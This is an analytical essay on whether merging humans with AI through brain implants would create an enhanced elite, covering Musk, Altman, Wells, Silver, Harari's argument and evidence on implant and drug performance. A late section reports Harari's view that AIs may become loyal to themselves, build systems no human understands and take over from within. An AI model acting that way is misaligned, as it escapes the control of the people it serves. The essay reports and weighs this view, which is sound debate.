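# The objection that merging humans with AI would create an enhanced elite and leave most people behind

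## Merging with machines and the fear of a divided humanity

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), merger means joining human minds to AI closely enough that the AI works as part of the person, usually through a brain implant. Some technology leaders recommend it as a way for people to keep up with machines that may soon be more intelligent than they are. A common objection is that the rich would buy the upgrade first and use their new abilities to stay ahead, splitting humanity into a superior caste and a majority whose work nobody needs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave this objection its best-known form, though the fear behind it goes back to the nineteenth century.

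### Who wants merger, and why

The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, told a summit in Dubai in February 2017 that a fast link to the brain might solve "the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017). He was referring to the danger that people lose control of AI and the danger that they have nothing left to contribute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post that humanity could serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (the small program that starts a larger one) or could work out what a successful merger looks like (quoted in The Debrief).

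People who want to merge humans with AI share the motive of keeping pace with it. In *Elon Musk's new venture seeks to allow us to add extra memory*, the philosopher Peter Singer explains that Musk sees no way to stop the building of ever smarter machines and therefore wants to connect people to computers until they are as clever as the best AI, however clever it becomes. Musk sees the obstacle as bandwidth, the speed at which information passes between a brain and a machine. Output is the biggest problem because a person can type or talk only so fast.

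This defensive argument is awkward for its proponents, because a stronger case for merging implies a worse outlook for people who cannot afford it. If people must merge to stay useful, being unable to afford it is a much greater loss than being unable to afford a sports car. Investors seem to partly recognize this. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes entrepreneurs and investors who anticipate AI so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. The $252 million went to Merge Labs, a company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. OpenAI joined the first funding round because, according to its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), such devices will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI.

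People use the word "merge" for very different things. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) points out in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that Altman has applied it to everything from a close friendship with a chatbot to uploading a brain to the cloud. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil expects robots the size of red blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries in the late 2030s. They would link its top layer wirelessly to "digital neurons" on remote computers, and he expects intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045 as a result. Anyone with a phone can already have a chatbot friend, but nobody can yet sell an upload or a nanorobot. Brain implants fall between these extremes. They already exist but require surgery, and most of the argument about a divided humanity is about them.

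### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Nerve cells signal to one another with small electrical pulses. Electrodes near the cells pick up those pulses, and software decodes them, for example by matching a certain pattern to the intention to move a cursor left. A computer then carries out the command.

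In *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance describes the case of Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident. On 28 January 2024, Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot then sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, so that the electrodes lie right against the neurons. A unit the size of a US quarter sends their signals wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh moves the cursor by thinking about where it should go, which lets him browse the web or play chess.

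Decoding is difficult because no two people produce the same brain signals. *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a short 2022 explainer from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress, counts this among the main obstacles to the technology. A new user therefore goes through rounds of training in which both the user and the system adapt. According to GAO, the user learns to produce signals that the system can recognise, while machine learning (software that finds patterns in examples) translates those signals into commands for a device.

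Arbaugh's implant reads brain signals, while other devices write, sending pulses into the nervous system so that a person perceives or does something the body's own signals did not cause. Cochlear implants, which restore hearing, and the electrodes that ease Parkinson's symptoms both work this way. Neuralink is pursuing both reading and writing. *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) covers its two products, Telepathy for paralysis and Blindsight for blindness. Telepathy reads intended movements, while Blindsight has to deliver an image to a brain that gets none from the eyes. Merger in any strong sense would require both reading and writing, because someone with an implant that only reads can control a computer without a mouse but still has to look at a screen for the answer.

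Some BCIs need no surgery. In April 2021 US regulators authorised a wireless headset that helps stroke patients regain control of an arm and hand. It records electrical activity from outside the skull, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Implants pick up a cleaner signal because less tissue lies in the way, but they bring risks of infection and rejection. Some designs compromise by resting the electrodes on the surface of the brain. The need for surgery matters a good deal to who gets enhanced, because a headset could spread like any other gadget, whereas the devices with the best access to the brain, at least in present designs, require an operation.

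Therapy gives people a normal ability they have lost or never had, while enhancement raises the abilities of people who are already healthy. The objection is about enhancement, so it doesn't apply to an implant that lets a paralysed man move a cursor again. Singer observed in 2017 that the implants then in use, including pacemakers and cursor-moving electrodes, did not lift anyone above normal healthy ability. The one exception Singer gives is the artist Neil Harbisson, who has an extreme form of colour blindness. An antenna in his skull turns colours into sound and also lets him hear infrared and ultraviolet light, which humans cannot see. A single device can therefore both repair a deficit and exceed the norm, and a rule that allows therapy but restricts enhancement will have to deal with such cases.

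Governments already distinguish between therapeutic and enhancement uses of neurotechnology. The term covers devices that measure, analyse or influence the nervous system (UK National Commission for UNESCO, 2026). In November 2025, more than 190 countries adopted a UNESCO Recommendation on neurotechnology that treats the two uses differently, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. A brochure on the Recommendation from the UK National Commission for UNESCO lists social inequality from uneven access among the risks.

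### Two human species: Wells and Silver

The idea that class differences could become biological is much older than the brain chip. In H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller from Victorian London goes some eight hundred thousand years into the future and finds that humanity has split into "two distinct animals". The Eloi, who are small, pretty and idle, live above ground, while the pale Morlocks shun the light and tend machines in tunnels below.

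In the Time Traveller's first explanation, the economic gap between "the Capitalist and the Labourer" of his own day keeps widening. Industry moves underground and the workers go with it, while the rich close off more and more of the surface for themselves. A long and expensive education gives the rich habits that the poor do not share, so marriages between the classes, which had held the species together, become rare. Each group then adapts to where it lives, and over time the species divides without anyone buying an enhancement.

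The Time Traveller then discovers that his theory is wrong, or at least out of date. Perfect security has made the Eloi weak and dim, and the Morlocks, who still clothe them, now eat them. People who cite Wells as a prophet of the enhanced elite tend to leave this part out. His upper class begins with every advantage and loses its position because it has stopped doing anything for itself. The story is fiction and proves nothing, but it illustrates why the modern objection needs to show that an early lead would last, which is often just assumed.

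In *Remaking Eden* (1997), Lee Silver, a geneticist at Princeton University, described how genetic engineering could divide humanity. *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998) presents a scenario set in Washington in 2350. A tenth of Americans are "GenRich", short for gene-enriched. They carry synthetic genes that laboratories designed and their ancestors paid for. The rest are "Naturals". The GenRich control the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. Naturals do low-paid service work and manual labour, and their children attend state schools that teach only what such jobs require.

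In Silver's scenario, the split widens because genetic enhancements accumulate. GenRich children inherit their parents' synthetic genes and receive new ones as embryos, so each generation starts further ahead than the last. In the 22nd and 23rd centuries, some Natural families still raise enough money to move their children into the GenRich class. Later the genetic gap grows too large, and this movement nearly stops. GenRich parents press their children not to marry Naturals. Sociologists can find only a few mixed couples, 90 per cent of them infertile, and scientists in the story expect the two classes to be separate species by the end of the millennium.

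Silver supported genetic technology, and Reason's *Liberation Biology* presents him as a cheerful fighter against its critics on the left and the right. This gives his scenario some weight, since he had no interest in frightening people off. In it, ordinary parents, not a tyrant, create the division through individual purchases meant to help their children do well. He doubted that any ban would stop them, because a clinic needs only common equipment and can run as a small business anywhere in the world.

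The biology behind the forecast has held up less well. National Geographic's *Fear of a Eugenicist Planet* objects that making a child significantly smarter would require altering hundreds or perhaps thousands of genes whose interactions nobody understands, and that genes account for only about half of the variation in intelligence. It also rejects the prediction of a new species, because species form when barriers stop genes from flowing in and out, and wealth only partly blocks that flow. The argument about species seems right, but it undermines only the most dramatic part of the forecast. A biological caste, a class set apart by real differences in ability and not merely by wealth or law, does not need to be a separate species. It requires only that its members can do things others cannot and that outsiders cannot join.

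Wells and Silver also both imagine an upper class that still needs the lower one, as machine-minders or as servants. In Harari's version, AI does the work, so the upper class no longer needs the majority, which then can't bargain by withholding its labor.

### When the upgrade is a device

Silver's division takes three centuries because genetic enhancement advances only once a generation. Parents alter an embryo and wait some twenty years for the adult, and the next round of improvements goes to the grandchildren. An implant works in the person who buys it, so a gap between buyers and everyone else could open within years. It could also close within years, because an adult who missed the first version can get the second, whereas a Natural in Silver's America cannot go back and change the genes set at conception.

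Children also don't inherit implants biologically, so a family has to buy the advantage again in every generation, and people who differ only in their hardware can still marry and have children together. This removes the mechanism behind the split in Silver's story. Rich parents can still leave their children money for implants, but this kind of divide lasts only as long as most people can't afford them, and competition or a public health service can lower the price.

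The maker of an implant can improve its software from month to month, or stop doing so, whereas genes stay as they are once in place. Vance remarks that Arbaugh, who received Neuralink's first implant, was getting the worst one it would ever make. Rich people who go first would pay the most for the poorest version and would need another operation to replace the hardware.

Merging with machines would also make enhanced people dependent on their suppliers. The GenRich no longer need the clinic once they are born, but people with implants need repairs, security fixes and spare parts, possibly for decades. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) lists long-term support among the unsolved problems, along with who owns brain data and what insurers will cover. The dependence is greater in Kurzweil's version because the added intelligence runs on remote computers. Torres asks who would own the machines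 on which digital minds exist, and the same question applies to a merged mind that is still mostly biological. If a handful of companies own those machines, the enhanced would be privileged customers, ranking below the people who can switch the service off.

Governments can also regulate the suppliers. Silver's small clinics could evade a national ban, and something similar has happened with implants. Phil Kennedy, a pioneer of the field, found US rules so restrictive that he went to Belize, where a surgeon was willing to put electrodes into his brain. But surgery abroad does not provide years of software updates, and a company that sells those is easier to find and license than a secret laboratory.

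### The worry in 2026

Torres predicted in July 2026 that "elites will 'merge' with AI" to survive the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that everyone else will be left behind. Torres argues mostly from character, reasoning that technology billionaires live in gated communities and build bunkers, so they will not share the cloud either. This may be a fair reading of their motives, but it is little evidence of what the technology will cost or whether it will work.

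A South Korean newspaper column from the following month is more specific. Hankyoreh published *서울대 졸업장보다 뇌 속 ‘칩’ 등급 본다?* (2026), roughly "Will employers look at the grade of a brain chip before a Seoul National University diploma?", by Son Hyun-joo, a futurist at Jeonju University. Son imagines a job interview in Seoul in 2050. The 26-year-old applicant has top exam results and a mathematics degree from the country's most prestigious university, but nobody asks about either. The interviewer reads out the model of his chip, its speed of 450 bits per second and his endurance score of 92, then frowns at his empathy score of 68 and wonders whether he has skipped an update. The interviewer also asks which grade of chip he plans to have implanted over the next three years and whether he agrees to a contract that turns his brain data into revenue.

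Son calls this order "neuro-meritocracy" and thinks it would be harsher than the ranking by university that Koreans know. The old system was unfair, but it let people believe that a poor child could rise by studying. Once people can buy ability, effort no longer closes the gap, and society starts to blame people for lacking upgrades rather than for laziness.

The column's evidence is medical. It cites an American with the paralysing disease ALS who has communicated through a BCI for about two years, and the first implantation in China of a device approved for sale. To get from these cases to the interview room, Son relies on a pattern treated almost as a law, that technology begins by repairing and ends by enhancing. Glasses led to smart glasses, hearing aids to earpieces that translate, and medicines for patients to study drugs. The pattern is good evidence that healthy people will want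 implants, but much weaker evidence that implants will do anything for them. Glasses are also hardly a luxury today. Son thinks a class society will arrive if expensive enhancement stays with the wealthy, but doesn't treat this as inevitable. Son calls for BCIs to be available to everyone through the public health system, and for people to have legal rights over their own brain data before the technology is widespread.

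## Harari's argument, step by step

Harari, who teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of humankind. He wrote *Homo Deus: A Brief History of Tomorrow* because interviewers kept asking him what would come next, and he developed his argument about an enhanced elite in talks and interviews around that book. An early version appears in *Death Is Optional* (Harari and Kahneman, 2015), a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on the website Edge. *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* (Smith, 2016), whose title is a fair summary of the argument, reported on the first night of the *Homo Deus* world tour, in London.

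Harari doesn't number his steps, but they can go in this order:

1. Medicine is moving from healing the sick to upgrading the healthy.
2. Upgrades will cost a lot at first, so only a small elite will have them.
3. The people who buy them will become more able in fact, and not just richer.
4. Once this gap opens, closing it will be almost impossible.
5. Meanwhile, machines will take over most of the work for which armies and employers need people.
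6. Governments and elites will then have little reason to pay for the health, education and welfare of the majority.

Harari concludes that this century may produce an upgraded elite and, beneath it, a "useless class" of people who have no military or economic use and therefore, he thinks, no political power.

### From healing to upgrading

Harari expects the shift in medicine to happen almost by accident. MPR News' *Are cyborgs in our future?*, which carries highlights of his February 2017 interview with the American broadcaster NPR, includes his example of Alzheimer's disease. If doctors learn to repair a damaged memory, the same methods will very likely improve a healthy one. He describes three routes to an upgrade: altering the body through genetic engineering, joining it to machines through brain-computer interfaces, and building beings with no organic parts. Merger is the second route,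 and he tells NPR that people may end up "merging completely with their smart phones and computers".

Harari also thinks upgrading is inherently unequal. He tells Kahneman that healing has a norm, and doctors try to bring anyone who falls below it back up. Upgrading has no norm that could apply to everybody, so he calls it elitist "by definition". This conclusion is too hasty, because vaccines give healthy people a resistance they did not have, yet he lists vaccination among the medical advances that reached everyone. He can fairly say that upgrading has no end point. Doctors can tell when they have cured a patient, but they have no obvious way to tell when they have upgraded someone enough, and rich people can always buy more.

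### Why the gap would last

Harari told MPR News only that upgrades will be expensive "at least at first", so his case depends mostly on the claim that nobody could close the gap afterwards. He says in the same interview that this is because the rich would by then really be far more capable than everyone else. That would explain why they win the best jobs, but not why other people couldn't buy the same upgrade ten years later. Literacy, for example, spread even though people who could read were more capable than people who couldn't.

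Harari gives a better reason in the conversation with Kahneman, where he responds to the point that antibiotics also began with the rich and eventually reached everyone. He says medicine spread in the twentieth century because states needed millions of healthy soldiers and factory workers, and so paid for mass medicine. If machines do the fighting and manufacturing, states lose that motive, and an upgrade that starts with the rich may stay with them.

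Harari applies similar reasoning to whole countries. China missed the Industrial Revolution but largely caught up some 150 years later, thanks to cheap labour. He says the next revolution will manufacture bodies and minds, which will make cheap labour worthless, and countries that fall behind will not get a second chance.

In both cases the gap lasts because the people left behind have nothing to offer. But products can reach most people without the government's help. Mobile phones spread because companies wanted customers, even though no army needed every citizen to have one. Even if Harari is right about the state, he still has to show that competition would not lower the price of an upgrade. A defender could answer that people without wages would have little money to buy upgrades, but that answer again makes the lasting gap depend on the loss of work.

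### Kings, peasants and HIV

Harari thinks this inequality would be new because the rich would be more capable than everyone else. In Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), the transcript of a talk in New York, he says that kings were no braver or more creative than peasants, though they may have imagined they were. The differences between them were economic, legal and political. New technology could turn these into differences in ability and split humanity into biological castes.

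Harari's May 2017 Guardian essay, *Are we about to witness the most unequal societies in history?*, begins thirty thousand years ago with hunter-gatherers in Russia, who buried some of their dead with thousands of ivory beads and others in a bare hole. He writes that such groups were still more equal than any later society because they owned so little, and lasting inequality requires property. An upgrade would also let people turn property into ability.

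The Times Higher Education reviewer of *Homo Deus* doubts that this would be a break with the past, because technology has always helped some people and missed others. For example, the reviewer writes that HIV was still a death sentence in Africa when Western medicine had already brought it under control. On this view, Harari mistakes a larger version of an old pattern for a new one.

Harari could answer that HIV drugs keep people alive without making them cleverer than their neighbours, whereas an upgrade changes what a person can do. This distinction has some force, but less than he suggests, because schooling and good food in childhood also change what a person can do. Princes got more of both, so a peasant who may have been the king's equal at birth was hardly his equal by thirty. An implant is also more like schooling than royal blood, because surgeons could in principle give one to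 anybody.

Harari's own example creates another difficulty for his argument. If kings ruled peasants for thousands of years without being more capable, an elite can stay in power through land, soldiers and laws, without superior ability. Superior ability might make such an elite harder to overthrow, and it would make the old excuse for its rule, that rulers are more capable than the people they rule, true for the first time. The reviewer's word "magnification" therefore seems about right, but a large enough magnification would still cause most of the harm that Harari fears.

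### Two causes, four societies

Upgrading at the top and redundancy at the bottom have separate causes. An upgraded elite requires a way to improve healthy people, while redundancy requires only machines that do people's jobs. Harari acknowledges this in his Carnegie Council talk, where he says that elites could lose interest in the masses "even without bioengineering". A few minutes later, though, he describes the superhumans and the useless class together, which makes it easy to forget that either could exist without the other.

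In a hypothetical country, doctors use implants only to help paralysed patients, and nobody healthy wants one. AI makes nurses and electricians more productive but doesn't replace them. The owner of an AI company may be ten thousand times richer than a nurse but still needs nurses, and so does the government. Life there is roughly as it was in the twentieth century, but with better machines, and the inequality is about money.

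Suppose that country's lawyers, surgeons and fund managers get an implant that doubles their working memory. They take the best jobs and have their children fitted with the same device. The nurses resent it, but they can still go on strike, and the treasury still depends on their taxes. They can demand the implant from the public health service. Their hospital also has a reason to pay for it, because a nurse with twice the working memory is probably a better nurse. This society is close to Silver's America of 2350. It is unpleasant, but most people in it have some means of changing it.

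In a different hypothetical country, nobody has upgrades, but AI and robots do nearly all the work and a few thousand shareholders own them. Like Harari's kings, the shareholders are no cleverer than everyone else. The rest of the population depends on law and custom. Harari expects the Swedes to be fine, because a government with a strong welfare tradition would tax the big companies and perhaps pay everyone a basic income. He worries about Bangladesh, where millions of textile workers could lose their jobs to machines whose owners pay their taxes in California. He considers it a fantasy to expect Washington to support those workers.

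The Swedish example is hard to reconcile with his claim that elites stop investing in people they don't need. A Swede who loses a job to a machine is as redundant as a Bangladeshi who does. If the Swede is safe, political institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, at least within one country. Both workers need a claim on the income from the machines, so rules about brain implants would not help them.

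Harari's full picture combines the implants with the redundancy, and the two are hard to reconcile. If AI has made ordinary workers unnecessary, it is unclear why anyone would need upgraded ones. If the implant doesn't let people keep up with AI, the elite has no useful work either, and its members stay on top because they are shareholders, not because they have implants. If the implant does let people keep up, it would also make the unemployed useful again (leaving aside that copying software is cheaper than operating on a person), and only its price or a legal barrier would keep them out of work.

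A biological caste could therefore draw its power from its abilities only if AI were good enough to replace ordinary people but not good enough to surpass people with implants. Musk's case for merger assumes that people with implants could always keep pace with AI, which nobody has shown.

### A possibility, not a prophecy

Harari often says that he isn't predicting anything. He tells Kahneman that good prediction has become impossible and that his job is to widen the range of futures people consider. He says the idea that most people will lose their economic value is "not a prophecy", and adds that as a historian he is in no position to judge whether the technology will work. He is most cautious about brain-computer interfaces, saying that nobody has a clue what will happen once brains and computers can interact directly. If so, his argument about classes applies only to the years before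 merger works properly, and he does present the widening gaps as something that would happen while the trend is still gathering pace.

Harari is tentative about whether the technology will arrive but much firmer about its consequences. He says the gap becomes "almost impossible" to close and that countries that miss the train "will never get a second chance". He also declares the age of mass armies over, which the war in Ukraine has since made hard to accept as it stands. In the Carnegie Council talk, he calls it "very likely" that *Homo sapiens* as we know it will disappear within a century or two.

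Kahneman questioned the timing. He had worried as a graduate student, more than fifty years earlier, that computers would displace people, but it had not been a serious problem then. Harari replied with the story of the boy who cried wolf. He said the early alarms were false, but the threat gets closer with each generation and eventually arrives. That may well be true, but a forecaster who argues this way can dismiss any failed prediction as premature.

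Some of his forecasts have dates. In 2017 he told the Carnegie Council that the only argument left about self-driving vehicles was whether they would take five, ten or fifteen years to become common. They would then put taxi, truck and bus drivers out of work, he said. Nearly ten years later, driverless taxis operate in some cities and most drivers still have their jobs, though his fifteen years don't end until 2032. He did better on software. When people said displaced workers could become programmers, he answered that nothing guaranteed humans would stay better than computers at programming. That looks shrewd now that AI models write so much code.

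According to the reviewer in Times Higher Education, critics of *Sapiens* complained that Harari made mistakes whenever he left his own subject. Most of his argument about merger is outside that subject. His historical point, that ordinary people had power under conditions that may not last, therefore deserves more trust than his expectations about implants. The possibility that merger would divide humanity can justify precautions if the outcome is bad enough, but it doesn't show that the division would happen.

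### What Harari fears now

Harari has since shifted his attention from upgraded humans to AI. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an Atlantic article, Harari (2018) still wrote about the fear of becoming irrelevant, but the danger he warned of was that AI would concentrate power in a small elite and weaken democracy. In September 2023 Fortune quoted him as saying that humans had a few more years in control, "five, 10, 30", before AI took over. By the time of his book *Nexus* he was describing AI as an alien agent, and the title of Gardels's interview with him about the book, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, states his new thesis.

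The word "agent" has become central to Harari's argument. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for El País, he told Jiménez Barca (2026) that a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or commit murder, whereas an AI weapon could choose its own target and even invent another weapon. He made the same contrast at Davos in January, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

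Harari no longer makes the caste claim in his longest recent interviews. He doesn't mention an upgraded elite or brain implants in either Klein (2026), *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*, or *The next 50 years*, a mid-2026 talk. He doesn't retract the idea in them, but he talks about other things, particularly machines that need no human body to be powerful.

Harari's fear that people will become redundant has lasted better. He tells Klein that AIs are like a wave of immigrants who arrive at the speed of light, and that they will take a lot of jobs. Nicola Abe interviewed him in Lisbon for a piece that ran in several countries. Mladina's version, *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), roughly "When capitalism and humanity part ways", opens with his view that people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. The Spanish version, *A las grandes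 tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les resultan irrelevantes* (Abe, 2026), presents him as explaining how technocrats promote AI to do without humans.

He still expects an elite, but its power now comes from what it controls and doesn't require its members to be cleverer than anyone else. In *The next 50 years* he argues that two countries, the United States and China, and a handful of corporations could hold nearly all the code and data on which the world runs. Rome could not move Egypt's wheat fields to Italy, and Britain could not move Iraq's oil to Yorkshire, so some power always stayed in the provinces. A country that exports AI could also keep the ability to switch it off, whereas a Roman emperor could not disable the swords that merchants had sold to the Goths.

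Even these rulers may not keep control. Harari tells Klein that AIs might at first be loyal to the American and Chinese governments, but later they will probably be loyal to themselves. He expects them to build a financial system so complicated that no human being understands it, including presidents and central bankers. People would then be like horses at a horse sale, which see coins change hands but have no idea what money is. In 2017 Harari separated upgraded people from useless ones, but here he separates AI from all people, including billionaires.

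He also thinks there may be little time. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports his view that humanity may have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028. It adds that he agrees with Musk that money will disappear within ten years, in which case the price of an implant would matter little. At a London event in October he went further, treating a cruel human elite as the lesser danger. He said fascism is not the worst case because "Fascism is still human", a remark that The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) uses as its headline.

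His proposed remedies have changed along with his fear. In 2017 he asked for global governance of bioengineering and AI. Now he wants laws that deny AIs legal personhood, so that they cannot open bank accounts or run companies by themselves. He also wants companies to stop racing towards superintelligence.

At the London event, Harari also said that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one. This is a shaky rule of history, since he credits human power largely to large-scale cooperation, and the kings he describes ruled people as able as themselves. But anyone who accepts it has a motive to merge, because becoming as intelligent as AI would be one way to avoid the horse's position. The old worry about who could afford to merge then returns, provided that an implant can make a healthy person more capable. Harari says he has no expertise on that question.

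## Would a brain implant make healthy people more capable?

There is no direct evidence that a brain implant makes a healthy person more capable, because the companies developing implants are testing them on people with serious illnesses or injuries. Most of what researchers know comes from those patients. Researchers also have a good deal of evidence about healthy people who take stimulants or work with AI through an ordinary screen.

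### What implants do in late 2026

Neuralink had 21 recipients in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by November. That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that the trial is for people with ALS. Neuralink's other studies cover severe loss of speech and paralysis from spinal cord injury, and its *Clinical Trials* lists an upcoming study of vision.

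Implant recipients can control a cursor soon after surgery. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* reports that the first British recipient, who has motor neurone disease, moved a cursor the day after surgery in October 2025. Other participants have steered a robotic arm and, in a video from July 2026, an electric wheelchair. *420亿估值背后* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, treats the wheelchair as a proof of concept whose safety and reliability have yet to be shown.

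Speech has improved the most. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who used a speech implant independently for two years and works full time with it. In October, Neuralink said that one participant in its speech study had reached 75 words a minute within a week, choosing from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and getting about one word in 17 wrong. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (IT之家, 2026) notes that the company did not say what the task was or whether the performance lasted. A competitor, Paradromics, announced in September that its first participant had talked with her grandchildren by phone.

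The brain signals an implant records drift, so a decoder that works on Monday may make mistakes by Thursday. In Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, a researcher on a study of typing by thought compared the implant to a musical instrument that needs tuning every day. The Russian site SecurityLab reports in *Рекорд мозга* (2026) that Neuralink has since trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and that some users now need about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

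These are large gains for people who could not otherwise speak or use a computer, but a healthy person can already do both, usually faster. The companies intend to go further. Paradromics says it aims to restore and enhance human abilities, and Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, has spoken of a healthy person receiving an implant by about 2030. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk said that before healthy people receive the device, thousands of others should have used it for years at minimal risk. Only some 30 people have received it, so 2030 looks early by that standard. But Musk also said that Neuralink would try to give its paralysed patients better than normal abilities.

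### The cursor record and the megabit

In one narrow skill, the company says it has already done so. Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among many options carries more bits. The usual test shows a grid of squares and asks the user to click on the one that lights up. The standard score is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds,

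where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits.

Neuralink (2024) reported that Arbaugh, the first recipient, had a daily best of around 8 bits per second. In October 2026 the company announced a record of 11.32, which on the 900-square grid would mean 69 correct clicks a minute. Neuralink puts able-bodied mouse users at 8 to 10, so the record holder would beat most of them. However, a practised healthy person with a mouse is still well ahead. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives 17.1 as the best score of a Neuralink employee using an ordinary mouse.

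Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study, used a different task and measured only about 5 to 6 bits per second for the mouse. The Brainfingers headset needs no surgery, which may make it easier to sell to everyone, but it scored 0.3 to 0.5, more than ten times slower than the mouse.

Musk told Fridman in 2024 that Neuralink would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years. More than two years later, the best published cursor score has risen by about 40 per cent. It would have to grow another 88,000-fold to reach a megabit per second by mid-2029.

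Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second in *Think Fast*, but it ran that benchmark before its human trials. The benchmark measures how much information the hardware can carry, not how much a person can express through it.

### Why the thumb may not be the bottleneck

Musk's case for merger depends on that difference. He argues that slow output holds people back, and he told Fridman that for an AI communicating at terabits per second, a conversation with a human being would be "like talking to a tree".

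Zheng and Meister (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron* in 2025. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour carries about ten. They count only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. Using nearly a century of experiments, they find rates between about five and 20 bits per second for activities as different as typing and solving a Rubik's cube. They call the feeling that the mind is much richer than what comes out of it "the Musk illusion", according to Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*. Meister says that Musk, if wired to a computer, could communicate with it no faster than by telephone.

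Implants are already close to that ceiling, according to a rough calculation. English text carries about one bit per letter, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before them. At five letters a word, multiplying a speed in words per minute by five and dividing by 60 gives bits per second.

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary typist | 40 | 3.3 |
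| Neuralink speech participant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Very fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 150 | 12.5 |

The absolute numbers depend on the method. If each word counts as a free choice from 125,000, it carries about 17 bits, so the implant delivers 21 bits per second and conversation delivers 42. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives a close figure of 40 for transcribed speech. By either method the implant runs at half the speed of talking, so a healthy person who replaced dictation with it would lose time.

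The estimate of ten bits has critics, and *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) notes that Zheng and Meister expected it to upset many people. One serious gap is that researchers have measured people through their hands and voices, which might be slower than the stream of plans in the brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the size of any such faster stream is an open question. Some experiments avoid this problem. People who memorise long strings of digits have nothing to type while they study and can take their time when they recite, yet their rate of learning falls in the same range. That makes a hidden fast stream less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

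Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has a stake in the answer, doesn't dispute the slow rate. He argues that an implant still needs high capacity to find the few bits that matter, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate that takes only a few characters to send. He also says that people value rich experience for its own sake, and that nobody would swap their eyesight for a spoken description. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't suggest that a healthy user would think faster.

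Jiang explains why extra electrodes should bring smaller and smaller gains. A brain contains half-formed sentences and actions that the person is about to cancel, and a powerful implant could detect many of them. But people don't want to say every word that passes through their minds, so the user has to select and confirm the right ones, which takes time however good the recording is. Software that predicts the next word can reduce the number of choices, but if it predicts too much, the message comes from the software rather than the user.

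Musk told Fridman that people communicate less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day, as evidence of how slow they are. But speech can carry more than ten times as much, so the channel he wants to widen is unused most of the time, mostly because people are asleep, listening or have nothing to add.

Communication speed is also a poor measure of ability. A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys roughly five bits, whether the player is a beginner or the world champion. The champion is better at choosing which move to make. To create an enhanced elite, an implant would have to improve how people make decisions.

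### Drugs, currents and electrodes

Healthy people have been trying to improve their thinking with drugs for decades, and researchers have tested the popular ones in controlled trials. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled 47 studies of single doses. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, raised performance by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, raised it by 0.21, mostly by improving recall and sustained attention. The paper found no overall benefit from amphetamine.

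Tests of memory and attention are simpler than most work. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy volunteers the harder problem of packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. Each volunteer took the three drugs and a placebo on different days, without knowing which was which. On the drugs, people tried harder and spent longer but packed less valuable sets of items. Those who were above average on the placebo tended to be below average on a drug. A student from a rich family who buys these pills to get ahead may therefore do worse.

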